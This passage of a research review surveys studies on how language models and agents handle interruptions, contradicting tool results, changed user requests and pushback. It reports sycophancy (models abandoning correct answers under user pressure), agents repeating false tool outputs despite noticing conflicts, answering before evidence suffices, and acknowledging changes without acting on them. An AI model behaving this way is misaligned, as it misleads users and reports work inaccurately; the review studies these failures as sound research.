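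The results depended on what the training rewarded. When Li and Shi trained Qwen3-8B to get high scores from another language model acting as a judge, it met fewer of the factual requirements in a checklist when it reasoned than when it didn't. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct behaviour raised completion of the tasks with streamed speech from 48% to 73%, give or take 5 points between training runs. The judges were also unreliable. In an earlier comparison of seven models, one judge gave all seven higher scores when they reasoned continuously, while a judge from another model family gave all seven lower scores.

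Other training methods target particular failures. *Duopra* (2026) trains a voice agent with reinforcement learning and subtracts 0.6 from its reward for each value it uses that the user has already corrected. This addresses a failure described in *EchoChain* (2026), where a voice assistant acknowledges that the user wants to avoid caffeine and then recommends a caffeinated drink. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to take feedback from a person or another model at connecting words in its reasoning, which shortened the reasoning while keeping or improving accuracy. For hard stops, *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes scoring the answer at several cut-off points, rewarding extra reasoning that turns a wrong answer into a right one and penalizing extra reasoning that does the reverse.

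The most informative experiments are in *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that look up information in Wikipedia. In one example, a model has already found that Louis Dunbar played basketball for the Harlem Globetrotters when the user asks how many countries the team has played in. The model has to keep the team's name but stop treating it as the answer. Models trained on fixed questions often looked up the right evidence for the new question but then answered an earlier one. Thakur and colleagues call this answer-target anchoring.

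The training inserts new questions as ordinary user messages after a random number of searches, and rewards only the answer to the last one. If the model answers too early, the system deletes that answer before the next question arrives. The comparison models had the same supervised fine-tuning, search engine, reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) and number of training examples, but their questions never changed during reinforcement learning. Each test item splits a question that requires several searches into two to five smaller questions that arrive one at a time.

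When questions changed, the Qwen2.5-3B model answered 31.3% correctly, compared with 11.1% for its comparison model, and the Qwen3-4B model answered 44.6% correctly, compared with 36.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same or improved slightly. Both models also did better than their comparison models in about 200 conversations written by people. A GPT-5.5 judge marked 25.9% of the Qwen2.5-3B model's answers correct, compared with 11.9%, and 30.2% of the Qwen3-4B model's, compared with 6.4%.

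Practice with smaller questions explains at most part of the gain. Thakur and colleagues trained another pair of models on the same questions but gave each whole list at the start, without interruptions. These models reached 17.3% and 34.3%, still well below the models trained with interruptions.

Completed answers seem to make a model resist correction more than unfinished reasoning does. When the training episodes kept the reasoning that the system would normally delete, accuracy fell by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B. When the episodes also kept the premature answers, accuracy fell by 2.8 and 7.5 points. A model may therefore handle an interruption better before it has written an answer than just after.

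Thakur and colleagues also tried rewarding the change of direction itself. For a passage of reasoning h, the extra reward depends on

similarity(h, questions so far) − similarity(h, questions before the latest one),

so it is positive when the reasoning is closer in meaning to the updated request. This raised accuracy to 39.6% in Qwen2.5-3B but only to 45.1% in Qwen3-4B. It helped most with long lists. For items with five questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 26.9%.

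### Training on fixed questions

In the same experiments, Thakur and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned models before any further training, a comparison missing from Wu and colleagues' study. The table gives accuracy on the same four sets of questions, asked whole or as a series of interruptions.

| Model | Whole question, before (%) | Whole question, after fixed-question training (%) | With interruptions, before (%) | With interruptions, after fixed-question training (%) | With interruptions, after training with interruptions (%) |
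|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8 | 38.0 | 21.8 | 15.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.0 | 42.3 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.8 | 41.5 | 12.7 | 36.6 | 44.6 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on fixed questions raised accuracy on whole questions by 16 points but lowered it on interrupted ones by almost 7 points. We would expect this pattern if post-training made a model better at its task but less responsive to changes. An odd format cannot explain the drop, because the new questions arrived as normal user messages. Supervised fine-tuning is also an unlikely cause, since half of its 4,000 examples included interruptions.

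The other three models improved in both settings. In the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose less with interruptions than on whole questions, so the gap between the two widened. In Qwen3-4B, the gap shrank from 11 points to 5. A gap can also widen simply because a model started out weak, with little accuracy to lose, so the fall at 7 billion parameters is the only clear sign of harm. That fall comes from a single training run, and it is not much larger than the typical difference of about 3 points between repeated runs of the 3-billion-parameter model.

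Splitting the question into a list may cause more difficulty than the interruptions do. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on fixed questions scored 33.9% when given the original question, 16.5% when given the whole list of smaller questions at the start, and 11.1% with interruptions. About three-quarters of the drop therefore came from splitting the question. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with interruptions (36.6%) than with the full list at the start (34.3%). Thakur and colleagues did not run this check on the 7-billion-parameter model, so its lower score could be due more to trouble with lists than to trouble changing course.

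The same reinforcement learning algorithm raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with interruptions to 43.0% when some of the training questions changed partway through. Reinforcement learning in itself therefore does not explain that score.

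## Tool results that contradict an agent's expectation

An agent that searches the web or runs code receives new information after every action, and some of it contradicts what the agent expected. In a controlled game, reinforcement learning made models quicker to abandon a tool that kept failing, but only if they had sometimes done so before training. If they had almost never done so, the same training made them even more likely to keep using the tool. In experiments with larger models, some agents did not register a result at all, and some wrote down the right conclusion and then acted against it.

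### The agent loop

Most language-model agents repeat three steps. The model reasons about what to do, then writes an action such as a search query or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the prefix, and the model reasons again from there.

Suppose a coding agent calls a library function the way it learned to in pretraining, but a newer version of the library has changed the function. The error message is a correction partway through a trajectory, because it arrives after a plan, reasoning and a call that all assume the old version are in the prefix. Most agents also carry their reasoning and actions forward from one turn to the next, unlike gpt-oss-20b in the grid experiment.

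Tool results arrive in a place and format that the model knows from training, unlike the updates inserted into reasoning traces. But tool results are often ambiguous. A failed call may come from a typo, a temporary fault or a changed library, and the best response is different in each case. This makes it harder to judge whether an agent changes course too late, because the experimenter has to know when it should have changed.

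### A game with a known right answer

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text game in which the right moment to switch tools is known exactly. One to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. For a locked chest, the default tool is a key and the alternative might be a hammer. Normally the key works on 80% of attempts and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the chest has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing".

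If a chest has a 5% chance of having changed, the odds that it has changed are 1 to 19. The key always fails on a changed chest and fails 20% of the time on an unchanged one, so each failure multiplies the odds by five. After one, two and three failures, the odds are 5 to 19, 25 to 19 and 125 to 19, or probabilities of 21%, 57% and 87%. If π is the current probability that the chest has changed and the player has one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. After one failure, the key has a 63% chance of success and the hammer has a 21% chance. After two, the chances are 35% for the key and 57% for the hammer, so the ideal player switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

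The researchers trained small models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games they had generated. The scripted player in these games hedges by switching to the hammer 57% of the time after two failures, which matches its belief, although always switching would win more often. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding them for leaving the room in time. The table shows the switch probability, which is the hammer's share of the probability that the model gives to the two tools.

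| Chance that the chest has changed | Failures so far | Ideal belief (%) | Better choice | Switch probability before RL (%) | Switch probability after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21 | Key | 22 | 10 |
| 5% | 2 | 57 | Hammer | 56 | 77 |
| 30% | 1 | 68 | Hammer | 67 | 84 |

Before RL, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. RL made their choices more predictable in all three situations. It also made them more responsive: a second failure raised the probability of switching by 67 percentage points, compared with 34 before RL. The models therefore moved towards the sharp and responsive type described in the first section. RL closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play.

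### When reinforcement learning makes a model stubborn

The result reversed when the pretraining games rarely showed a timely switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When 1 in 23 of the pretraining decisions after two failures was a switch to the hammer, nine out of ten RL runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did, and RL reduced the small probability that these models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

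GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which is what happens when every attempt at a changed chest sticks with the key. On ordinary chests, meanwhile, attempts that use the key keep earning rewards. The model can learn to switch only from a group in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one with probability

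1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

The researchers added this up over all the groups in a run to get the expected number of successful groups, which they calculated from the original model before RL began. Across 400 runs, about one in ten learned to switch when this number was 10, about half when it was 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

Larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts because they covered fewer changed chests. A standard run has 102,400 attempts. In groups of 4, these cover 25,600 chests, of which about 1,280 have changed. In groups of 256, they cover 400 chests, of which about 20 have changed, so no more than about 20 groups can succeed. Only one of the ten runs with groups of 256 learned to switch. All ten learned to switch when the researchers showed the same 400 chests eight times each, but this also took eight times as many attempts.

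Models usually learned to switch tools on either all of the test obstacles or none. Across 210 runs with different levels of rarity, the model learned to switch on none of the nine obstacles in 138 runs and on all nine in 53. In one run, the probability of switching on one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though the model had never tried the alternative tool on that obstacle during RL. The models had evidently learned a general rule to try the other tool after the default fails.

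The researchers used the same 400 runs to fit the curve that converts the count into odds, so the curve's close match to those runs is partly a result of the fitting. The evidence for the count itself is stronger. In 910 runs with 13 variations of the training method, it always predicted success better than the number of winning attempts or the number of different chests solved. But the threshold varied, and runs with lower learning rates needed two to three times as many successful groups. The figure of 35 therefore applies only to this game and this training method.

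### Larger models after a failed action

The same researchers ran a preliminary test on a model with ordinary pretraining. They gave single decisions from the game to four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, and the model after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training. Post-training made the model more likely to switch after one failure. The final version switched 95% of the time when the link between obstacle and tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong.

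This is a rare direct comparison with a true base model, and it is evidence against the idea that post-training makes models more rigid. It doesn't show better judgement, though, because some of the switching may be overreaction. The instructions stated that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time, so a player who also thought changed chests were rare would usually try the same tool again. The final model also won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, so the researchers could not train it on the game.

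*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a test close to the ideal one described in the first section. The researchers collected 191 partial trajectories that contained a failed tool call, 100 from a model before RL and 91 from the same model afterwards, and had both versions take the next action from each one. The RL version corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the earlier version 27.2%, a difference of 27 cases. Because each version also received errors written by the other, the RL version was not simply recovering from familiar text. But the test had no condition without the error message, so the difference may partly reflect better tool use in general.

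RL on tools that always work may leave an agent poorly prepared for faults. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examined 808 failures by such an agent after temporary tool errors. In 53% of them, the agent made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In the other 47%, it made no call and often told the user to try again later. Training with faulty tools reduced the failures to 702. The agent made no call in about 240 of these, down from about 380, but made a wrong call in about 462, up from about 428.

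Other projects try to supply the successful recoveries that RL needs. *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports that an untrained agent's attempts rarely contain enough of them, and adds hints about which responses have worked for each tool and type of error. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) adds a diagnosis of the error to each failed attempt and samples several recovery attempts from there. This raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate by 5.7 points. Both methods are consistent with the key game result, though neither directly tests the effect of the number of successful recoveries.

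### Results that fail to register

In the key game, the model always took a failure into account when deciding, and only the weight it gave the failure was in question. Some agents instead continue as if a result had never arrived. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. In one example, the simulator reports a knife on a table, and the agent then thinks it still needs to find a knife.

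To find out what the agent believed, the researchers added a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key is in a box, to its history. They measured how far the agent leaned towards "yes" over "no", then subtracted its lean on the same question without any history. They made the result positive if it matched the true state of the house and negative if it didn't.

The researchers took this measurement at three points in 100 cases where an agent's reasoning had ignored a result. The value was near zero before the action. It became strongly negative after the agent wrote its action but before the result arrived, then rose slightly after the result but stayed negative. Agents trained with SFT and with RL showed the same pattern, which the researchers call belief inertia.

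The drop in the middle is the most informative part, because it suggests that writing an action is enough to create a firm expectation about its outcome. The last measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a negative value was almost guaranteed. The researchers had chosen these 100 cases because the agent's next thought was wrong, and in a separate check, the answer to the question agreed with the next thought in 92–96% of cases.

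The cases illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. If an SFT agent ignored one result in five and an RL agent ignored one in a hundred, their curves could still look identical. The researchers didn't measure any model from before SFT, so the cases also can't show whether post-training causes the problem. A crowded context is not the main cause, because 95% of the cases persisted when the agent saw only its two most recent turns.

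The researchers then added a true description of the house to the agent's history. The measured belief became correct, and the success rate rose markedly for both kinds of agent. So the agents could often act well once they had the right belief, although the description may also have contained facts that were missing from the tool result they had ignored.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents show a related failure, seeing a solution but not using it. They placed the complete solution to each task where the agents would come across it. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the solution in 97.5% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%. In a set of terminal tasks, three models saw a solution file in 79–81% of attempts and opened it in 37–50%.

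Ignoring these solutions is not quite the same as resisting a correction, because they offered unexpected help and did not contradict anything. A judge model that read the agents' reasoning found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap, though an agent might have good reason to leave an answer file alone. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. In the terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b used more of the solutions it saw when it reasoned more, rising from 18% at low effort to 46% at high effort.

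Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld version solved more AppWorld tasks (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but used the solution command less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). They suggest that agents learn to overlook surprises because the tool results in their training examples always fit the plan. Their three attempts to fix the problem with SFT all failed, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task. They could not compare the agents with base models because base models cannot run as agents.

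### Making the agent state what it expected

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy for belief inertia called Estimate-Verify-Update. After each action, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with the result, and writes an updated summary of the situation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without these steps. The table shows success rates on tasks unlike those in training. ScienceWorld is a simulation of school science experiments.

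| Training | ALFWorld, standard (%) | ALFWorld, with the added steps (%) | ScienceWorld, standard (%) | ScienceWorld, with the added steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.7 | 56.7 | 13.7 | 45.3 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 58.2 | 51.6 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 70.8 | 79.1 | 52.8 | 70.8 |

The gains are consistent, but comparing expectation with result may not explain all of them. The agent writes its "expectation" when the result is already in the prefix, so it is reconstructing a forecast in hindsight. The method also replaces the long history with a short summary. Another method that only summarises the history reached 64.9% on ScienceWorld. If the two methods had comparable training, the summary alone would account for about two-thirds of the gain over standard GRPO.

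Agents can also revise their expectations without any change to the model. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate list of rules about how the environment responds to actions. The agent is guided by a rule only after further tests have supported it, and stops using the rule if later results contradict it. With GPT-5.4 on ALFWorld, the system's success rate was 76.1% with learned rules and 44.8% without them.

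### Knowing better and acting anyway

An agent may notice a contradiction and still not act on it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false tool results. When search results contained a plausible wrong answer, the agents repeated it in 68% of cases on average, and in 56% of cases on questions they could answer correctly without searching. These agents readily accepted new information that they should have resisted.

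When Qwen3-235B-Think passed on a false result from an arithmetic tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of runs and stated the correct value in 64%. Six models adopted false results in 40% of cases when the results came from the tool, but in only 2% when the same output came from the user.

Yang, Song and colleagues also gave three of the models further training on search tasks. DPO on examples that favoured resisting false results reduced the adoption rate by 1 to 5 points. GRPO reduced it by 2.5 points in one model and raised it by 0.9 and 2.5 points in the other two. All three models had already had post-training, so these figures show only the effect of adding a little more.

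*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failing to update a belief from failing to act on it. In one task, an agent must find which of four cups hides a red cylinder. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, it should lift another cup before answering. Before each action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The researchers compare this line with the answers that the evidence still allows. If the line is wrong, the agent has misread the evidence. If the line is right but the agent answers cup 4 without checking further, it has failed to act on what it wrote.

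The researchers measured the second failure in three vision-language models on three benchmarks. They looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own output still listed several possible answers. Before further training, the models answered anyway on 3–68% of these turns, depending on the model and benchmark.

Their remedy uses a simulator to calculate which answers remain possible, then rewards the agent for gathering evidence while several remain and for answering once the evidence is sufficient. In the cups example, lifting another cup scores about 0 and naming cup 4 scores about −7.4, even if the cylinder is there. A reward based only on the final answer would give that guess full marks half the time. The table shows how many of all episodes ended with the agent answering, rightly or wrongly, before the evidence was sufficient.

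| Model | Before further training (%) | After GRPO on final answers (%) | After training on the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.0 | 72.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.3 | 88.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 | 84.7 | 42.0 |

Standard GRPO slightly increased early answering in every model. As in the key game, it was held back because the models learned nothing from groups of attempts that contained no success. These made up 19–53% of groups after 50 updates. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 point with GRPO and rose by 17.1 points with the new reward. All three models had already had post-training, so the high rates in the first column cannot show where the habit of answering early came from.

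The new reward mainly made the agents' actions match their stated beliefs more closely. After training with it, they answered on only 0.1–2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own line named several answers, but their lines were not consistently more accurate. When training rewarded only the accuracy of the lines, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 24.6% on new games of the kinds used in training, about the same as its 24.5% before training. It scored 35.3% after a similar amount of training that rewarded only its actions.

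The trained agents still had trouble updating their answers. When the trained Qwen3-VL-4B had settled on a wrong answer and took another step to check it, it named the same wrong answer in its next line 66% of the time. Across the three models, wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%, partly because the agents now gathered sufficient evidence more often. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate the remaining answers, so it can't be used for most real tasks with unknown or open-ended rules.

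## Users who change the request or dispute the answer

A user's message can change the goal of a task, point out a real mistake or dispute a correct answer. Post-trained models often act on valid changes and corrections only in part, yet many also give up correct answers when a user merely objects. Most comparisons between training stages find that post-training makes models easier to sway in conversation. This counts against the idea that post-training makes models rigid, but it doesn't show better judgement, because the models often yield to objections without evidence.

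### Changing a web task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* introduced InterruptBench, a test based on 165 tasks on working copies of five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each task into a flawed first request and a later message that restores the original task. The message can take three forms:

- An **addition** supplies a missing detail.
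- A **revision** corrects a wrong detail, such as a date or a product.
- A **retraction** drops a requirement that the first request should not have included.

The agent first works on the flawed request until it finishes. The researchers then replay the first 60% of its actions, insert the message and let the agent continue. In a baseline run, the agent never receives the message, but the researchers still grade it on the final task. The table shows success rates without and with the message, calculated from the paper's counts of paired outcomes.

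| Model | Addition (%) | Revision (%) | Retraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

The baselines show that the agents used the messages. Agents can almost never complete a revised task without receiving the revision, so nearly all of Opus's 54% completion rate must come from acting on it. Results for retractions are weaker evidence, because an agent that ignores the message still completes up to 30% of those tasks.

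The baselines don't show how much of the remaining failure comes from poor updating and how much from weak web skills. For that, the agents would also have to attempt each task with the full, correct request from the start. If N is the success rate without the message, U the rate with it and F the rate with the full request, the share of the possible gain that an agent achieves is

(U − N) / (F − N).

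For Opus on additions, U is 55% and N is 13%. If F were 60%, Opus would achieve about 90% of the possible gain, and its failures would mostly reflect the difficulty of the websites. If F were 90%, Opus would achieve only 55% of that gain. The benchmark has no run that measures F, so either could be true.

Each model's success rate is similar whether the user's message is an addition, a revision or a retraction, and the final task is the same in all three cases. Revisions contradict the work already done, while additions often fit with it, so an agent that had trouble changing course should do much worse on revisions. The similar rates suggest, though only indirectly, that web skills are the main limit on success.

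Agents may do worse when the change is split into several messages. In another experiment, they received three changes, which were a mixture of additions, revisions and retractions. Once all three had arrived, Opus completed 42% of the tasks, roughly 10 percentage points less than with a single message, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as they had with one. The first requests also differed between the experiments, so the number of messages may not be the only cause.

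Some added messages seemed to make the models fail. Mistral completed 14 tasks without the added message but failed 5 of them with it, and Opus failed 1 of the 22 it had completed. Agents can also fail a second attempt by chance, and the researchers did not repeat the baseline to measure how often this happens.

The paper's main example shows how an agent can accept a change without carrying it out. A user asks it to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and requests a route. The user then says the trip starts at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point, but it leaves the old one in the form and reports times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it edits the form and recalculates the route before answering. Web agents therefore have to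 undo the effects of their earlier actions as well as change their plan.

An apparent copying error weakens the paper's finding that late interruptions hurt only the smaller models. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on every website at three of the four interruption points. At the 60% point, both are listed at 28%, which is close to DeepSeek's 30% in the main experiment but far from Haiku's 38%, so Haiku's figures are probably the wrong ones. Without Haiku, the clearest decline is DeepSeek's, from 30% with early interruptions to 24% with late ones.

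### Ten rounds of correction

Users who change a request don't usually explain how to fulfil it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an easier case, where models receive detailed help with their mistakes. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini was given the right answer and any worked solution, and it explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

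Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME problems, even the best models ended 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they ended 3–8% below it.

Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with it, compared with 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. Each GPQA question has only four options, so a model that ruled out every rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even with no knowledge of science. Yet without detailed feedback, Maverick still had 14% of the questions wrong at the end. On other multiple-choice sets, Jiang and colleagues found that models kept choosing the same one or two options round after round.

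A classifier based on OpenAI's o4-mini attributed 63–100% of Claude's unsolved problems, depending on the question set, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Its labels matched human labels in 96% of the cases checked. The paper calls these failures "resistance", which may be too strong. No model scored above 20% on a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, probably because the models could not do the calculation even with help.

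In one of the paper's examples of resistance, the model may have been right and the answer key wrong. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Scout repeated its answer after the feedback rejected it. Borlaug's wheat is a common and defensible answer to the question.

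Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes and found little support for any of them:

- **Confidence:** in multiplication problems, the average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer did not predict whether the model would eventually get the problem right.
- **Familiarity:** models were not consistently more or less stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
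- **Complexity:** the number of reasoning steps a problem needs had little relation to stubbornness.
- **Difficult questions:** different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the problem.

The result on confidence is evidence against a simple link between predictable text and resistance to correction. It doesn't rule out a link between resistance and confidence in the answer, because the average also reflects confidence in the wording.

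They also tried to make the models' answers more varied. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round produced different answers but barely improved accuracy. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the target. Low variety therefore explains at most part of the problem.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In ordinary conversations, users often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details one message at a time. A model that answers before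 the user mentions the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting a request across several messages reduced the average score by 39%. When the same pieces arrived as a list in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

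Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. For a typical request, the models still did well in some conversations but failed badly in others. Lowering the temperature to zero didn't solve this problem. The pattern resembles the yes-or-no example in the first section, which combined varied answers with early commitment.

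The timing of the first answer fits this explanation. In programming and mathematics, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models also tended to build on their earlier attempts. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the request had arrived in pieces. But the models chose when to answer, and the conversations with late answers may have involved easier problems, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures.

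Another experiment comes closer to showing the effect of the earlier conversation. The user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of a split conversation. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Whole request | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time | One at a time, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

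In both the second and last columns, the final message contains everything the model needs. The main difference is that in the last column it follows a conversation that includes the model's own attempts. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower there and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, despite having extra chances to answer. Repeating the request removed about half of the loss, so both the scattered information and the earlier conversation seem to matter.

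Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10–20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same kinds of task, scored from 0 to 1. Splitting the request lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, and more than 0.2 for both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

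They also measured how much of the loss came from the models' own replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks graded as right or wrong, this fixed 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

Averaged over all tasks and models, the score rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the request. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.223 when the model had to call software functions to a loss of 0.133 in programming. The models' earlier programs evidently contained useful work as well as mistakes.

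Replacing one reply at a time gave similar results. Of 237 conversations chosen because splitting the request had hurt the score, 63.7% had at least one reply whose removal improved the result. That share is high partly because each conversation had about six replies to try. To allow for this, Li and colleagues also regenerated some of the Qwen3-14B conversations without removing anything. Compared with these, removing a reply improved 57 of 219 results and worsened 35. A model's earlier replies can keep it on the wrong course, but removing a single reply usually made no difference.

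### Giving up a correct answer

When the user is wrong, unlike in the cases so far, the model should resist, but post-trained models often give in. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared base models with later checkpoints on questions they had answered correctly. When the user replied "Are you sure?", the three base models suitable for the test gave up their answer in at most 20% of cases at almost every level of confidence, and hardly ever when they were most confident. Post-trained models gave up correct answers more often, and already did so after SFT. DPO then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, but each further stage made it worse in OLMo-2.

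Post-trained models yielded even more when the user named a wrong alternative. The models followed the user's suggestion in 12–52% of cases when the original question included the sentence "I think the answer is X", and in 61–100% when the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered. This counts against the idea that writing an answer always makes a model harder to persuade.

A question like "Are you sure?" is some evidence that the answer is wrong, because users probably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose they challenge 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A challenge then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by six. A model that was 90% confident should drop to 60% and keep its answer, while one that was 60% confident should drop to 20% and reconsider. A model should therefore change its answer more often when it was less confident to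 begin with.

When the user asked "Are you sure?", the post-trained models gave in less often if they had been more confident. But when the user named an alternative, OLMo-2, Mistral Instruct and Llama-3.1 Instruct gave in about equally often regardless of their confidence. The paper describes this as compliance rather than a response to evidence.

Other studies disagree about which stage is responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO in Olmo 3 7B and then stayed level through RLVR. In the DPO data, one model wrote the preferred responses and another wrote the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was compared with the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. DPO can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when the examples have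 nothing to do with agreeing with users.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes sycophancy more to SFT, which usually caused the largest single rise across three model families. When users stated an opinion, DPO raised sycophancy by another 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3, while a related preference method made no difference in SmolLM3, a small open model.

The same paper also contains evidence against blaming post-training. On questions with a right answer, the base models already had high rates of regressive sycophancy (changing to a wrong answer under pressure from a user), and the rate was lower after SFT in all three families. These findings seem to conflict with the results for the base models that stood by their answers after "Are you sure?".

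The kind of pressure and the choice of questions may explain the difference. A base model that is only guessing will often switch from a right answer to a wrong one when asked again, whatever the user says. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by placing a verdict on a moral question in the model's reply, then comparing what happens when the user gives an opinion, challenges the verdict or adds a neutral remark. It also repeats the test with the opposite verdict, so that a model's preference for one side isn't mistaken for agreement with the user.

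### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to advice

A model can be too reluctant to change its answer and still give too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated the two effects, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then told it the answer and accuracy of a fictional second model, which let them control the advice. In half of the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

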